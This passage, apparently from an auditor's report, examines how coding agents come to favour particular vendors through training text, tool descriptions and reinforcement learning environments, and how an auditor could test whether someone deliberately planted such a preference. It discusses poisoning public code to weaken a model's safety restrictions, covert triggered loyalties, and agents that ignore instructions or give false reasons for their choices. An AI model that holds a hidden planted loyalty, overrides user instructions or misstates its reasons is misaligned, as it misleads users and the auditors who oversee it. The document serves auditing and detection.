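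Before and after training, the model chose among the same five language-detection APIs in 500 trials each time, with the same prompts and settings. It picked the target API in 0.6% of trials (3) at the start, 12.2% after one third and again after two thirds of the training, and 12.8% (64) at the end.

Since the researchers changed only the model's training, the result is good evidence that exposure can cause a preference. But even text saturated with one product did not make that product a favourite, since an equal share would have been 20%. Almost all of the gain came from the first third of the text, and the rest added less than one percentage point.

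The experiment covers one small model and one API, and it compares the model only with its own earlier versions. Further training on any text might have disturbed the old preferences and caused some of the target's gain. An auditor who repeats the experiment should train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. The trials also showed the model all five APIs with their descriptions. Exposure during training may matter more when a coding agent has to recall products itself, because it cannot choose a product it does not recall.

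Somebody wrote these documents on purpose, and a vendor could also write some and publish them where model developers collect training data. Evidence that a preference came from training text therefore doesn't prove that it was accidental.

### Descriptions, simple features and shared favourites

Tool descriptions in the prompt had a large effect on which APIs were picked. Blankenstein and colleagues altered tool names, descriptions and parameter descriptions, and measured the shift in picks by total variation distance. When they scrambled the descriptions and parameters for Gemini, 45% of its picks moved to a different API. Scrambling only the most popular API's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs moved 34%. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

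Even swapping the descriptions had unpredictable effects. It reversed the two products' shares in one group of APIs but barely changed them in another. When the researchers scrambled nearly all the meaningful text, the picks became more concentrated instead of evening out. Models evidently have other preferences that guide their picks when the descriptions are useless.

The researchers also tried to predict each API's share of picks from seven features, including its age, the length of its description and how closely that description matched the users' questions. The match with the questions was the best predictor, but together the features explained only 14% of the variation for GPT-4.1 mini and 39% for ToolLLaMA, the highest of the models. The GPT-4.1 mini result is no better than chance, because seven random features would explain about 14% of the variation across 50 APIs on average.

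GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model come from different companies, but their API choices were strongly correlated. GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA differed more. The correlation probably has a common source, but it may not be training text, because all the models read the same descriptions in the prompt.

Agreement between models is better evidence of a shared source in training when the prompt contains no descriptions. The eight models that Twist and colleagues tested had the same three most-used libraries (NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib), although the prompts named none of them. Similarly, *CreativityNeuro* (2026) asked models from three families, LLaMA, Phi and Qwen, for words as unrelated as possible, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three. Models trained on much the same web pages would agree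 in this way even if the companies didn't coordinate. If a preference appears in only one company's models, shared public text is a weaker explanation.

### Why market share is a poor guide to training text

Market share alone does not explain the models' preference for Amazon over Microsoft. In *The Invisible Hand*, Amazon's share of the cloud-hosting code was about 15 times Azure's, although its market share was only 1.4 times as large. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they treated market share as their best guess at its contents, expecting vendors with more customers to appear in more examples.

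A cloud provider's share of public code can differ greatly from its share of revenue. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2023) counted GitHub files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from written configurations. It found about 109,000 files for Amazon and 35,700 for Azure, a ratio of about 3 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the market.

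Sharpening could account for much of the remaining gap. At a temperature of 0.4, a 3 to 1 lead becomes about 16 to 1, close to the ratio in the generated code. The same sharpening would turn the market ratio of 1.4 to 1 into only 2.3 to 1. This calculation is a rough illustration, because the models wrote Python and not Terraform files, but it shows that a gap of this size could arise without anyone acting against Microsoft.

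Other explanations remain possible:

- Many of Azure's customers are large companies that keep their code private, so their spending adds little to public training data.
- The prompts asked for Python. If Azure's users write more of their code in other languages, such as Microsoft's own C#, a Python test will understate how familiar the models are with Azure.
- The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may have steered models away from some commercial products.
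- Developers filter and reweight their training text. They may also add their own material, and the researchers suggest that Google may have included good examples of its own services in Gemini's data, deliberately or not.
- Preference training or reinforcement learning may have strengthened a small tilt.

An auditor can easily test the language explanation by repeating the hosting requests in C# and without the words "open-source". If Azure's share rises sharply, the prompt caused much of the original gap.

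### Popular tools and the loop through public code

Training text affects how well a model can use a product, as well as how often the model suggests it. In the language tests by Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 solved 80% of the problems in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two much less common languages.

The researchers also had coding agents build 17 applications, such as a ticket-booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. They specified the frameworks, then only pasted error messages back to the agent until the application worked or the agent reached a limit on attempts. Established combinations, such as React with Express, usually worked within three attempts. Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five or never worked. On specialised tasks, mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while niche tools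 needed five to ten.

Current popularity doesn't fully explain these results. In the researchers' figures, FastAPI had more GitHub stars than Spring Boot or Django, both of which were in successful combinations. FastAPI is newer, so there may be less code and documentation for models to learn from. The combination of FastAPI with Svelte may also be rare, even though each is popular.

Gu and colleagues argue that the advantage reinforces itself. Agents succeed more often with popular tools, so developers use those tools more and publish more code that depends on them. Later models train on that code and get even better at using the same tools. The researchers measured the difference in success but not the rest of this loop, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI from the popularity the tools already had.

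Later measurements show that a lot of generated code is entering the loop. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI wrote about 29% to 30% of Python functions from US contributors by the end of 2024. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked when 26,883 GitHub projects first showed signs of using a coding agent, and found that adoption accelerated sharply again at the start of 2026. Generated code is hard to remove from a training set because, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out, developers often mix it with their own and don't always label it.

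These figures measure how much code models generate, not whether that code strengthens the next model's defaults. Suppose people choose a leading product 60% of the time, a model amplifies that preference to 84%, and the model writes 30% of the next training set. The leader's share of the text would rise to about 67%, and a new model that amplifies the preference to the same degree would choose it about 94% of the time. Over further generations, the leader's share of the text would level off at just over 70% if people kept choosing as before, but would keep rising if they copied the models.

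This loop has some limits in practice. In established projects, agents mostly reuse the libraries that people chose and rarely add new ones. Newer products can also displace older ones, as Drizzle did when Claude Opus 4.6 chose it over Prisma. The loop could plausibly strengthen defaults over time, but showing that it caused a particular preference would require comparing training sets from different years.

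### Checks an auditor can run

When the prompt contains a list of options, the easiest check is to reorder it. The auditor rotates the list, as Blankenstein and colleagues did, and sees whether the model keeps picking the same product or the same position. Models differed a lot in that study. DeepSeek-V3.2's preference for certain positions was twice as strong as its preference for certain APIs (0.50 against 0.25), while the largest Qwen3 model showed the reverse (0.17 against 0.33). The auditor should also reword the system prompt and change which competitors are on the list. With GPT-3.5, rewording sometimes led the model to pick quite different APIs, though it still favoured some over others.

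Renaming products shows whether a preference depends on what the model has learned about a brand. The auditor replaces a product's name in its documentation with an invented one and puts the real name on a rival's documentation. If the model's picks follow the real name, it is relying on a learned association. If it still picks the product with the original documentation, the content of that documentation is the more likely cause. For a library, the auditor can install a copy of the SDK under the invented name so that the code still runs. A model may recognise a famous SDK by its function names, so the auditor should change those too in some runs. Names had a weak effect in the API experiments, but most of those APIs were little known, so the result may not hold for brands like AWS.

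Many requests to coding agents contain no list or documentation to reorder or rename, but the code itself may still contain clues. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) explains that models choose library versions from what they saw in training and cannot check which release is current. With web search off, an old version number suggests that the model is repeating old text. Another clue is that an agent returns to a familiar library after being explicitly told to use a different one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes research agents that did this, sometimes after wrongly blaming an error on the library they had been told to use.

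The auditor can test the training-text explanation more directly by counting how often each vendor's imports, endpoints and key names appear in the training data. The counts are made separately for each programming language and kind of task, and their ratios are compared with the model's picks. Counts by year help separate older human code from the recent mixture of human and AI-written code. When the training data is open, a model's habit can be traced very precisely. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. For a closed model, the auditor needs the developer to run the counts, because public GitHub totals are only a substitute.

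If a vendor's share of mentions in the relevant training text matches its share of the model's picks, the text could explain the preference, though other causes may have added to it. A mismatch is more informative. If the vendor is rare in that text and the model still picks it most of the time, frequency is a poor explanation, and the auditor should look for a cause elsewhere in training or in the prompt.

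Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, can show when the preference appeared. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining may not follow instructions well, so the auditor should give it the beginnings of code files to complete and record which SDKs it imports. The finished model should complete the same files so that the comparison is fair.

When the weights and data are open, an auditor can also swap the fine-tuning data between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models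 with the same fine-tuning data did, so pretraining was the main source of these biases. This might not hold for vendor preferences, especially in agents that have since had extensive reinforcement learning.

The same design would work for vendor preferences. If a preference depends on which pretrained model is used and not on the fine-tuning data, it probably comes from the pretraining text. If it changes with the fine-tuning data, the auditor should search that data for the vendor's name. If it is absent after both pretraining and fine-tuning but present in the finished agent, it must come from a later stage of training or from the program that runs the agent.

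## Checking whether reinforcement learning environments could have produced the preference

Reinforcement learning is the main later stage of a coding agent's training. Even a grader that checks only whether the program works can favour a vendor if code using that vendor's product passes more often than code using a rival's.

### What an environment contains and who builds it

Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with the files, settings and simulated applications that determine what those actions do. Each task also has an instruction and a grader.

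A typical coding environment contains a repository with a failing test, and the grader reruns the tests after the model changes the code. Other environments imitate commercial products. In a clone of Airbnb, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

Specialist start-ups build many reinforcement learning environments, and AI developers also build their own. Companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Barber and Denain think product companies that have partnerships with AI developers probably often help build tasks around their own software. One of their examples is OpenAI's shopping partnership with Shopify and Stripe. That partnership can't fully explain Stripe's lead in payments, because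 Anthropic's Claude Code also picks Stripe most of the time.

Their interviews and the reports they cite give these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Clone of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality clone of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

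Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also put a cloned website at about $20,000. They count more than 35 sellers and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of cloned sites. The cloned products include Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and the AWS terminal. A model that trains on the AWS terminal gets practice with Amazon's cloud, but it won't get the same practice with Azure unless someone builds an Azure environment too. Developers also reuse environments for later models, so a missing environment could affect several generations of models.

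Estimates of total spending vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even $50 million would buy 25,000 tasks at $2,000 each. An auditor therefore probably couldn't inspect every task by hand, and should start with those involving the product categories where the preference appeared.

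### How a test of function can favour a vendor

A training environment may have one vendor's SDK installed but not a rival's. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, an automated system that turned public Python projects into 10,159 environments. In each one, an agent must rebuild a whole project from a written description. RepoFactory installs the project's dependencies and then cuts off the internet. If those dependencies include Amazon's `boto3` but not Google's storage SDK, an agent that writes code for Google's storage service cannot download the SDK it needs, and its attempt fails.

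Without a network, a managed service works only if the environment contains a mock, a local stand-in that answers the program's calls. If the environment has a mock for Amazon S3 but not for Google Cloud Storage, correct code for Google Cloud Storage will fail even when its SDK is installed. RepoFactory excludes projects that need external services, unless their tests use mocks or local connections. A rule like this keeps many managed services out of training, which could favour local databases and code that the agent writes itself. This might help explain why newer Claude models build more features themselves, but RepoFactory's rules are not evidence of how Anthropic builds its environments.

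The tests may also require one product's API. RepoFactory's developers found that working code can fail because its function names or import paths differ from those in the tests, so their system checks that the task description mentions every name the tests import. This makes the task fairer, but when the names belong to one vendor's product, the description effectively specifies which product to use, and the agent gets practice with a product it didn't choose.

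Routine checks can miss all of these problems. RepoFactory accepts an environment if the original project's code gets full marks and an empty workspace gets none, so an environment that rejected every rival SDK would still pass. An auditor with access to the environments can write a correct solution with each competing product and submit each one to the grader. If only one passes, the environment favours that product, whether or not its builders intended it to.

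A vendor can gain an advantage even when every product works, because the model may already be better at using one of them. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote much better code with the geographic library GDAL than with Shapely. Reinforcement learning would reward such a model for choosing GDAL. That may suit the user, who gets working code, but the model would choose Shapely less often because it uses the library poorly, not because the library is worse.

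Finally, developers often use successful runs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. RepoFactory ran Qwen3.8-Max five times on each environment, kept 10,947 runs that scored above 0.5 and passed quality checks, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them. Those runs came from 5,577 environments, and the other 45% contributed none. If runs that use a certain product fail more often, that product will become rarer in the examples.

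The rule for keeping runs can also have the opposite effect. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which describes a set of coding tasks called OpenSWE, kept correct runs only from tasks that a model had solved once or twice in four attempts. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that require product A and 60% of the time on tasks that require product B. If attempts are independent, the rule keeps an average of 0.33 runs per task for A and 0.84 for B. The examples would then favour the product that the model uses less well. An auditor therefore needs the exact rule, not just an assurance that the developer kept successful runs.

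A model fine-tuned on runs by another company's model can pick up that model's preferences. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, fine-tuned Qwen models on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A control model trained this way might share the preference that an auditor is trying to measure.

### A toy model of how small advantages grow

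A simple calculation shows how a modest difference in pass rates could become a strong default. It is an illustration, not a description of any real training run. Each vendor $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and its share of the agent's choices is its weight divided by the total. Each update multiplies the weight by a factor that depends on the vendor's pass rate $s_i$:

$$w_i(t+1)=w_i(t)\,e^{0.5\,s_i}$$

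Suppose the agent starts by choosing vendor A 55% of the time and vendor B 45% of the time, and its code passes 80% of the time with A and 60% with B. Each update multiplies the odds in favour of A by $e^{0.5(0.8-0.6)}=e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. After 20 updates the odds have grown by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39, from 55:45 to about 9:1, so the agent chooses A 90% of the time.

Now suppose the agent starts at 50/50 and passes 70% of the time with either product when it is available, but B is unavailable in 30% of the tasks. B's overall pass rate is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After 20 updates, the odds in favour of A are $e^{2.1}$, or 8.17 to 1, and A's share is 89%.

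| Updates | A's share when the model is better with A | A's share when B is missing from 30% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 63% |
| 10 | 77% | 74% |
| 20 | 90% | 89% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The final shares are almost identical, so an auditor could not tell from the agent's picks whether a difference in skill or a missing package caused the preference. The auditor could distinguish the two by comparing pass rates for each product with and without the package installed.

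### What the toy model leaves out

The factor of 0.5 is arbitrary, so 20 updates do not correspond to any specific number of real training steps. The toy model also lets A's share grow without limit, while many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the best mix under such a penalty is each choice's starting share times $e^{V/\tau}$, rescaled so that the shares sum to 1, where $V$ is the choice's average reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The toy model has the same form. Its 20 updates of 0.5 multiply the pass rate in the exponent by 10, which matches a $\tau$ of 0.1. A penalty of that strength would hold A at 90%, and halving it would let A reach 98.5%.

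Under this formula, no choice disappears completely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty can still push a real model toward very few of the valid answers, because the model may be unable to reach the ideal mix.

The toy model also ignores how often the agent tries each product. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a different rule for training that simply maximises average reward:

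$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

In this equation, $p_i$ is the share of choice $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its average reward minus the average across all choices. Suppose two SDKs both pass 80% of the time, and the agent uses one for 40% of tasks and the other for 20%. It uses a third SDK, which passes half the time, for the remaining 40%. The average reward is 0.68, so the first two SDKs each have an advantage of 0.12. But $p_i a_i$ is 0.048 for the more common of the two and 0.024 for the other, so the more common one's lead grows even though they pass equally often.

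Sinha and colleagues argue that this happens even when all the rewards are equal. But in their equation, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so a preference for one choice could arise only by chance.

A real agent can also look at its workspace before it chooses. If B is missing from 30% of tasks, the agent may learn to check what is installed instead of forming a lasting preference for A. Vendor choice is one of many decisions in a long run, and mistakes elsewhere make its effect on the score harder to learn. Practice with A could also make the agent better at using it, which would change the pass rates.

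### Evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing habits

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly what the training text contained. It included three collections of solved maths problems, two in recognisably different styles of code and one in ordinary sentences. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to school maths problems and rewarded only correct answers, so the format did not affect the score directly.

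The models soon wrote nearly all their answers in a single format, usually the one that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in another, and the less common style became dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in the pretraining text, the starting shares stayed similar, but the first style became dominant instead. It had been less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. An auditor therefore cannot predict which style will dominate from popularity or pass rates alone.

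The format a model settled on also depended on its size. With the same pretraining text, a model with 150 million parameters settled on code, while one with a billion settled on sentences, its least common format at the start. Two models from one company could similarly end up with different vendor preferences, as Amazon's Nova models did in VIBENCH.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the other formats. When Zhao and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on the models' own correct answers, the formats shifted only slightly. This suggests that fine-tuning on successful runs has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning. But they restarted from the original model in every round, which probably kept the effect from building up.

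Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) later studied how reinforcement learning affects rare choices. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. When the researchers fine-tuned models to make the quotation more likely before starting reinforcement learning, the models learned it quickly.

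Giving models credit for partly correct answers let them learn behaviour they almost never produced at first. This would probably do little to teach them to use an SDK they rarely choose, because there is no intermediate step between importing one SDK and importing another.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied small models in a puzzle game where a familiar tool sometimes stopped working but an alternative would succeed. The training method compared groups of attempts at the same problem, so a group could teach the alternative only if at least one attempt used it and won. When the pretraining games rarely showed the alternative at the right moment, none of 90 runs learned to use it. Training also reduced the small probability the model had given the alternative by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much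 training, 15 of 20 runs learned to use it. Reinforcement learning could likewise lead a coding agent to almost never choose a rival SDK that works perfectly, because the agent seldom tries it.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve when it followed supervised fine-tuning, but widened that range when applied directly to a pretrained model. An auditor should therefore ask about the order of the training stages.

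An uneven mix of training tasks also doesn't necessarily create a general preference. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle, but the model initially chose between them at random. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on puzzles split 50/50, 75/25 or 90/10 between the two types. With every split, the share of forward solutions closely matched the share of puzzles that suited them and accuracy was nearly perfect, because the model had learned which method suited each type of puzzle.

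If vendors work the same way, a training set made up mostly of Amazon projects would teach an agent to use Amazon in Amazon projects without changing what it does in Google projects. But an empty project has no clue about which vendor to use. Every puzzle in the experiment included a comparable clue, so the results don't show what an agent would choose in an empty project.

Habits can also spread beyond the tasks that rewarded them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But during training, use of the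 words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI later found many examples containing these words in its fine-tuning data.

The case shows that a reward can create a preference nobody intended, and that the preference can spread. The reward was for style, so the case is weaker evidence about rewards based on whether code passes tests. OpenAI's method is still useful, because an auditor can group attempts at the same task by vendor and check whether attempts using one vendor consistently score higher.

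### Which projects supply the tasks

Public sets of coding tasks can draw very unevenly on their source repositories. SWE-Gym, which Pan and colleagues built, has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories. Nearly a third come from the data library pandas and 1% from the plotting library bokeh. *SWE-Dev* (2025) collected about 38,000 tasks from 4,413 repositories and calls its set diverse because over 4,000 of those repositories supply fewer than five tasks each. By the same figures, more than half of the tasks must come from under a tenth of the repositories. OpenSWE has 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories, an average of 3.5 per repository.

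Some repositories used in benchmarks belong to vendors. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) uses Anthropic's Python SDK and Microsoft's command-line tool for Azure, among many others, to test the automatic construction of environments. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which evaluates agents, includes 64 tasks from deepset's Haystack, five from Hugging Face's smolagents and one from OpenAI's Agents SDK, all of which are tools for building AI applications. Neither benchmark is for training, but a model developer who selected training tasks similarly could unintentionally give a model far more practice with one vendor's code than with another's.

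Repository counts are still a poor measure of the vendor mix. A task from the pandas repository usually involves repairing pandas itself, not choosing a data library for a new project. RepoFactory also classified environments by the packages they depend on. It found data validation and serialisation tools in 32.7% of them and networking tools in 28.6%, but did not break the figures down by vendor. An auditor should count the vendor SDKs each environment installs, the services it mocks and the products its successful runs use.

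Large developers draw on public projects too. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Products that are common in public code may therefore get an advantage in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Even if a preference first becomes strong during reinforcement learning, public code may still be its source.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

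No published experiment appears to have varied the mix of vendors in reinforcement learning environments and then measured which vendors the model chose. These environments are therefore a plausible but untested cause of vendor bias. In the closest test, Blankenstein and colleagues changed the pretraining text rather than the environments.

A suitable experiment would train copies of one open model on identical tasks and change only which SDKs work. The tasks might ask for a program that stores uploaded files, without naming a product. The grader would upload a file through the finished program and try to get it back, so it would not depend on any vendor's function names. The experiment needs four versions:

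| Version | What works in the workspace | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Vendor A's SDK and a mock of its service | Gives A the advantage |
| B only | Vendor B's SDK and a mock of its service | Gives B the same advantage |
| Both | Both SDKs and both mocks | Shows the effect of the model's existing skill |
| Neither | Unrelated tasks that involve no file storage | Shows the effect of further training in general |

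The researchers should measure choices outside the training tasks, using new requests in empty projects where both products work. If $P_A$ is the share of these requests for which the model picks A, the effect of the swap is

$$E=\frac{P_A(\text{A only})-P_A(\text{B only})}{2}$$

If the model picks A 70% of the time after the first version and 40% after the second, $E$ is 15 percentage points. Because the tasks are the same, a general preference for A from before training should largely cancel out.

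The training must be long enough for the model to discover the less familiar product, B. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run had a 50% chance of learning the alternative when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a success with it, and a 90% chance when about 80 were. Suppose the starting model uses B in 2% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of those. Each attempt then has a 1.2% chance of succeeding with B, and a group of eight has about a 9% chance of including at least one such success. At that rate, it would take about 380 groups to reach 35 and about 870 to reach 80. Those thresholds came from very small models and changed with the training settings, so the researchers would need a pilot run.

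They should also repeat each version several times from different random starting points, because runs with the same settings sometimes ended at opposite extremes in the puzzle experiments. Thousands of answers from one trained model would not reveal this variation, so they should calculate uncertainty across training runs as well as prompts.

To test how far any preference spreads, the researchers should also make requests in projects that already use A or B, and requests for a different kind of product, such as a message queue. If the swap changes choices only when the workspace resembles the training tasks, the model has probably learned to respond to its surroundings. If it also changes choices in empty projects, training environments can create a default. The researchers could then make both products work in every task, name the required vendor in the instructions, and vary the split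 of tasks between the vendors from 50/50 to 90/10 to see whether extra practice alone has the same effect.

Even a clear result would not prove that environments caused the preference in a particular commercial agent. To test that, the agent's developer would have to install the missing SDKs and mocks in its own environments and rerun reinforcement learning from the checkpoint saved before that stage.

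## Judging whether a preference was planted

Uneven training text and lopsided environments can both give a model a strong vendor preference that nobody intended. Someone with access to training could also create such a preference on purpose, and the resulting code would look the same. An auditor therefore has to ask how much more likely each finding would be if someone had planted the preference than if it had arisen by accident.

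### The argument from benefit

Gemini 2.5 Flash favours Google's products, and Google earns money when developers use them, but these facts alone do not show that Google planted the preference. To conclude that a vendor or its ally planted a preference that benefits the vendor, one must also assume that the vendor or ally could have influenced the model's training and that the preference was unlikely to arise without that influence.

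Whether a model favours a vendor depends on the test. In single answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the control models did, but in agent runs it chose Google more often than they did.

The fact that a vendor benefits from a default is weak evidence that the preference was planted, because any uneven default benefits the vendor chosen most often. The three control models in VIBENCH, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, chose Google in 28.2% of their single answers. Google benefits from those choices, but few people would conclude that it had tampered with the models.

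Checking who had access to a model's training also rules out fewer parties than it seems to. Google trains Gemini, but outsiders can sometimes influence a model too. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, after which users could get around the model's safety restrictions. The word "ally" brings in still more parties, because large cloud companies have investors, partners or customers throughout the AI industry.

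The argument's last premise is its weakest. Popular products, familiar documentation and missing SDKs can all produce a preference without any action by the vendor that benefits. Even if someone planted the preference, it may not have been the vendor. An employee who owns shares in a database company could plant a preference for its product without telling anyone at that company.

Knowing who would benefit from a planted preference still helps in deciding what to test. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 people who would be high-priority suspects as beneficiaries of a political loyalty, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading developers. An auditor of vendor choices can often start with a shorter list, the main vendors in one product category.

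### Working the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a finding should change an auditor's mind. It multiplies the odds before the finding by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the finding $E$ is if someone planted the preference:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{not planted}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{not planted})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{planted})}{P(E\mid \text{not planted})}$$

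In the agent runs by Catal and colleagues, four of the seven affiliated models scored more than 15 points above the controls: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nova Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose an auditor is examining one of them and uses these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, before any test, that someone planted a preference for the maker's products | 1% | Assumption |
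| Chance of a score above +15 if someone did | 90% | Assumption |
| Chance of a score above +15 if nobody did | 57% | Four of seven, assuming that all seven are innocent |
| Likelihood ratio of a second, independent finding | 20 | Assumption |

The starting odds of planting are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The score's likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.57, or about 1.58, which raises the odds to 0.0159 and the probability to 1.6%. The increase is small because high scores are common even if no model has a planted preference. The second finding multiplies the odds by 20, to 0.318, and raises the probability to 24%. That would justify a serious investigation, but planting would still be the less likely explanation.

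Other inputs give different answers:

| Change to the inputs | After the score | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 24% |
| The starting probability is 10% | 15% | 78% |
| Innocent models exceed +15 only 18% of the time | 4.7% | 50% |
| Models with a planted preference exceed +15 only 30% of the time | 0.5% | 10% |

The 57% is the least reliable figure because it assumes that the models under investigation have no planted preferences, and it is based on only seven models from five companies. The 18% in the table is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for four out of seven (57%). Even using 18%, the score alone leaves the probability that a preference was planted below 5%.

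The last row covers the case where someone planted a preference meant to appear in only a few situations. Such a preference would barely raise a model's average, so a high average would be slight evidence against planting.

The second finding must also be independent of the first. Catal and colleagues repeated their test in another agent program, and the four models again scored well above zero. This confirms that the tilt is real, but an accidental tilt would also appear in both programs, so the auditor can't multiply the odds again.

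### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Six kinds of evidence could have a likelihood ratio well above 1.58:

| Evidence | What accident predicts | What planting predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The preference appears only under narrow conditions | The conditions have some link to the choice, such as the programming language | The conditions may have no link to it, such as the customer's name |
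| The model gives false reasons | False reasons are about as common for other vendors | False reasons are concentrated on the favoured vendor |
| The model overrides explicit instructions | It switches to whatever is familiar, whoever sells it | It switches mainly to one vendor |
| The favour extends beyond code | The favour is mostly limited to software, or follows the vendor's general reputation | The model may also defend the vendor in news summaries or investment advice |
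| Sibling models lack the preference | Models with similar training usually share it | Only the models that the planter could reach have it |
| Training records mention the vendor | Examples come from ordinary sources, in ordinary proportions | Someone added or reweighted examples without a good recorded reason |

Each of these findings can also have an innocent cause.

A preference that appears only when the customer is a particular bank looks deliberate, because the bank's name should not affect the choice of a message queue, but such narrow conditions can also arise by accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied an irrelevant detail in the system prompt, such as who the code was for. Without such a detail, 19% of the model's code had security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial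 control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones.

CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It considers another explanation more plausible, that training on Chinese political rules taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and this association also affected its code. The study compared 121 versions of the prompt, and about six of that many comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so an auditor should repeat any suspicious condition with new tasks.

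A prompt can also produce behaviour that resembles loyalty. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company, and their advice served the personal incentives of the CEO they reported to, although nobody had trained them to serve that CEO. An auditor who finds a preference in one company's version of an agent should therefore repeat the test without that company's system prompt.

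**False reasons.** In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment code that contained secret keys and wasn't valid PHP, then assured the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. If an agent defended a poor vendor choice this way, its dishonest-looking answer wouldn't prove that the preference was planted, because models often give wrong explanations for choices that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the options changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, yet neither model ever mentioned the order in its explanation.

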